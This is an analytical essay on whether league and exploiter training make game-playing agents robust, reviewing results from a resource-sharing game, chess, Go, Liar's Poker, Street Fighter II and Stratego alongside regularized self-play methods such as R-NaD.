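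*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) proves that in two-player zero-sum games, an agent's exploitability approaches zero if it repeatedly improves its strategy against its exact worst-case opponent. Repairing one weakness after another can therefore work, provided that every repair responds to the worst remaining attack. *ApproxED* (2023) replaces the exact opponents with learned ones and reports better results than earlier methods in various games with continuous choices. Neither result covers an exploiter that fails to find the worst attack in a huge game.

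### A small game in which exploiters helped

In *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), training against learned exploiters reduced exploitation. Six agents share a resource for 100 steps, and at each step every agent either claims it or yields. A single claimant gets one whole unit. If several agents claim, a fraction c of the unit goes to waste and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whoever has the least so far. Cooperative agents try to share evenly, so a selfish agent can exploit them by claiming when they yield.

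Savcı measures exploitation as the selfish agent's share of everything the agents collect, divided by its fair share. A score of 1 is fair, and a score of 6 means the selfish agent took everything. One group of cooperators trained against a fixed opponent that always claimed. Another trained in a league that added a newly trained exploiter each generation and kept the old ones. Savcı then froze the cooperators and trained a new exploiter against them.

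| Fraction wasted when agents compete (c) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-opponent training, fresh exploiter | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| League training, fresh exploiter | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| League training, opponent that always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

The league reduced exploitation by fresh exploiters at every level of waste. At the two lower levels, Savcı also tried training with one adapting exploiter or a group of four, and both worked about as well as the league. So the cooperators apparently needed opponents that adapted, but not a full league.

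The last row, where c was 0.9, is much less encouraging. The fresh exploiter scored only 1.20, but an opponent that claimed at every step scored 3.93. The cooperators had learned to punish claiming by claiming too, so the exploiter waited until near the end of the game to claim, when little time was left to punish it. An opponent that always claims keeps claiming even when punished, and at high waste the cooperators gain very little by continuing to punish it.

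Part of the gap may come from how Savcı measured exploitation. The exploiter trained to collect as much as possible, but the score measures its share of what everyone collected. Always claiming wastes a lot, so this strategy can increase the selfish agent's share more than its total. Even so, the fresh exploiter failed to reveal a serious unfairness that a strategy as simple as always claiming could cause.

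This is a small cooperative game with two actions. It isn't zero-sum, so the scores don't measure exploitability in the sense used for StarCraft. The results do show that exploiter training can work against opponents similar to those in training, but also that an agent can do well against a newly trained exploiter and still do badly against a different opponent.

### When exploiters stop winning

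Exploiters may win less often because the agent has become harder to exploit or because the exploiters have become weaker relative to it. The second may have happened late in AlphaStar's training.

Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter for chess that proved too weak. It learned to beat a copy of an AlphaZero-style agent saved early in training, after 50,000 batches, but failed against copies saved after 100,000 or more. The finished agent was still beatable, since even when it searched ahead, it could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program with adjustable difficulty, above level 5. The researchers think their exploiter, which started from a random network, never won a game it could learn from.

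Wang and colleagues dealt with this problem in Go by first training the attacker against older versions of KataGo that searched little or not at all, then making the target stronger as the attacker improved. AlphaStar's main exploiters had a similar curriculum, but they started further behind the main agents after each restart. This may be why the exploiters in ROA-Star's copy of the league became less effective over time.

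A long series of failed exploiter runs still provides some information. The earlier estimate of the league's size implies about 132 runs by main exploiters. If each run independently had a 1% chance of finding a particular attack, there would be a 27% chance that all 132 missed it. If all of them had failed, one could be fairly confident that each run had no more than about a 2% chance of success. This would limit how easily this kind of exploiter finds an attack, but not how much damage the attack does once somebody knows it.

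*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) tracked exploiters' success as its agent, Solly, trained. Solly plays Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how many times a digit appears in everyone's hidden hands combined. The bidder wins one unit from each other player if the bid succeeds and pays each of them one unit if it fails. In the main test, an exploiter played against two frozen copies of Solly, and each player had three digits between 1 and 3.

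The exploiters earned about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against later versions. Each exploiter trained for a million steps. One with a network four times as wide did no better.

Solly probably became harder to exploit, because the same search found a large weakness early on and only a smaller one later, but how much harder is unknown. Dewey and colleagues describe their exploiters' scores as a lower bound, so the fall in those scores doesn't prove that exploitability fell, let alone by a factor of about four. An optimal opponent might still earn 1.0 against the later Solly.

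### A fresh exploiter in Street Fighter

*Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Ding, 2026), contains the most direct test of league training. It uses Street Fighter II, a video game in which two characters fight with punches, kicks and special moves until one runs out of health or the time runs out. The agents see the same picture as a human player, and both players act simultaneously. All the agents play the same character, Ryu, with separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen.

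Ding compared five two-player training methods, all starting from an agent that had trained only against the game's hardest built-in opponent. Three use past opponents: fictitious self-play (FSP), Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) and a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side. In independent learning, the left and right agents train only against each other's current versions. Two-timescale learning does the same, but one agent learns much more slowly.

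Ding froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. He repeated this test three times for each agent. The table shows the results for the left and right sides, with the spread over the three runs. The last row shows the starting agent, which had no two-player training.

| Method | Training steps, in millions | Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
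|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96 ± 3% / 91 ± 3% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96 ± 2% / 90 ± 5% |
| FSP | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100 ± 0% / 95 ± 1% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97 ± 2% / 88 ± 5% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94 ± 5% / 94 ± 0% |
| Single-agent training | – | – | 99 ± 2% / 99 ± 1% |

The exploiters beat every agent in nearly every game. Two-player training was generally more robust than single-agent training, but only by a few percentage points, and FSP's left-side agent was no better. Ignoring draws, the exploiters' 94% win rate against the league's agents means that those agents' exploitability was at least 0.88 out of a maximum of 1.

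League training produced the highest rating on the left and came close to PSRO on the right, but its agents were about as easy to exploit as those from independent learning, which had used about a fourteenth as many training steps. Averaged over both sides, the exploiters won 94% of games against the league's agents and 93.5% against those from independent learning. On the right side, the league's agent was easier to exploit than those from independent learning, two-timescale learning and PSRO.

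The agents blocked some attacks sensibly, but human players could exploit them too, winning fairly consistently with a simple routine of defending and throwing well-timed low kicks.

The league's internal results looked better. At one stage of training, the left-side main agent beat every player on the other side at a high rate, except the current right-side main agent, so the exploiters the league had produced so far were no longer a problem for it. The thesis doesn't say whether the agent in the later test was the same one, or even whether it was a main agent, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a league by its own exploiters.

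A fair objection is that this league was tiny. Ding trained the agents on a single server and did not use human games. Each of AlphaStar's main agents trained for about 190 billion steps, compared with 647 million for one whole side of this league. Ding's fresh exploiter trained until it stopped improving, while the league's exploiters shared a limited training budget. Longer-trained exploiters might have exposed the same weaknesses in time for the main agent to fix them.

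The test may also be unfair to FSP and PSRO, which in theory should play a mixture of agents. Ding tested one agent from each method, and a mixture might have been harder to exploit. This objection doesn't apply to AlphaStar, which played with a single main agent for each race.

### Looking for an equilibrium without a population

A league tries to make an agent robust by collecting opponents for it. Other methods change the learning rule so that self-play settles near an equilibrium instead of going in circles. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces DeepNash, which uses a method called Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD). It repeats three steps:

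1. Choose a reference strategy, and change the game's rewards so that a player loses something by departing from it.
2. Use self-play to improve the strategy in this changed game until it stops changing.
3. Make the resulting strategy the new reference.

For example, suppose the reference strategy in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, which has an exploitability of 0.25. Let the penalty be 0.2 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, the same measure of difference that AlphaStar used. Ordinary self-play would jump from rock to paper and then to scissors. With the penalty, the players settle on about 35% rock, 37% paper and 28% scissors, where neither can improve its payoff by more than the added penalty.

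This mixture has an exploitability of 0.07. If it becomes the new reference, exploitability falls to 0.03 after the next round and 0.005 after another. The final strategy is a single policy that mixes the moves in nearly the right proportions, so nobody has to store old agents and draw one before each game.

Stratego is a two-player board game in which players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces. DeepNash learned it from scratch and reached human expert level without searching ahead or modelling its opponents. The DeepNash paper claims that training converged to an approximate equilibrium in practice, but the game is too large for anyone to check this by calculating exploitability exactly. According to Tseng and colleagues, its game tree is 10^175 times larger than that of Go.

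Regularized self-play does not remove every weakness in practice either, even in a small game. Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, also uses R-NaD. A trained exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands against it in the two-player game with three digits each, where R-NaD has strong theoretical guarantees. Solly's exploitability was therefore about 0.12 or more.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, made a much larger comparison with exact measurements. They used Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have between 6 million and 27 million information states (situations a player can tell apart).

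Calculating exploitability exactly requires querying the trained network for what it would do at every information state, then working through the full game tree to find each player's best response. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses Rudolph's software for one of its games, describes this procedure. It avoids relying on a trained exploiter, which could fall short of the best response by an unknown amount. Rudolph and colleagues needed only about 30 to 90 seconds per calculation.

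They tested the original PSRO, a neural version of fictitious self-play, R-NaD and another game-theoretic method. They compared these with three simpler policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent directly towards actions that earn more reward. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, updates the current policy π_t by choosing the policy π that maximizes

expected value of π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t)

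The first penalty keeps the policy near a reference ρ, and the second prevents it from changing too much at once. The other two methods do something similar by encouraging randomness and limiting the size of each update. All three train by ordinary self-play, without a population.

In over 7,000 training runs, the game-theoretic methods did not outperform the simpler ones. PSRO did badly in three of the five games and only occasionally succeeded in one version of Hex. R-NaD and fictitious self-play sometimes matched the simpler methods but were usually more exploitable. In head-to-head games, the simpler methods also matched or beat the game-theoretic ones.

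Population training is therefore not necessary for low exploitability in games of this size, and a population does not guarantee it. Some of the robustness people attribute to a league's varied opponents could instead come from a learning rule that keeps the agent's play suitably mixed. A fair test of exploiters would compare the league with well-tuned regularized self-play, as well as with the plain self-play and FSP that Vinyals and colleagues used.

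AlphaStar's penalty for departing from the supervised agent was of this general kind, but its reference was fixed, so it kept pulling agents towards human play instead of letting them settle closer to an equilibrium. TStarBot-X's later penalty is more like R-NaD because its reference was a recent copy of its own agent. Neither team designed its penalty to find an equilibrium, so the similarity only suggests an experiment.

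Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question even for smaller games. They used five games, four of them closely related, stopped training after 10 million steps, and tested only one version each of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play. They cite AlphaStar among the methods descended from fictitious play but did not test a league with exploiters.

Their results also can't show which method would win in StarCraft. A StarCraft agent has to discover useful plans that take thousands of steps, and a method that mixes known moves well may never find them. AlphaStar's league used human data and varied opponents partly to solve that problem, which is much less severe in tic-tac-toe. StarCraft also has too many possible situations for any computer to check the result by visiting them all.

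### Known attacks and all attacks

The evidence supports a distinction between doing well against known kinds of attack and being safe from every attack. Let K be a set of opponents that researchers have tried, or that a league has produced. The worst result against this set can never exceed the agent's true exploitability:

max over π′ in K of u(π′, π) ≤ exploitability(π)

Training against the opponents in K can lower the left side. It may also protect the agent from similar opponents outside K, as it did to some extent in Go and in Savcı's game. A larger and more varied set makes this protection more likely, which is a good reason to use many exploiters and keep the old ones.

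The right side can stay high throughout. After nine rounds of practice, the defended version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers, so each had a payoff of roughly −0.9. The attacker from outside the series still won 81% of its games, a payoff of 0.62, when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

An upper limit on an agent's exploitability must cover opponents that researchers have not tried. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, and a proof can set an upper limit when its assumptions hold. Failed attempts by exploiters do not establish such a limit. In a game as large as StarCraft, a league can therefore make an agent harder to beat with the kinds of attack it has met, but nobody yet has a way to show how much an entirely different attack could win.
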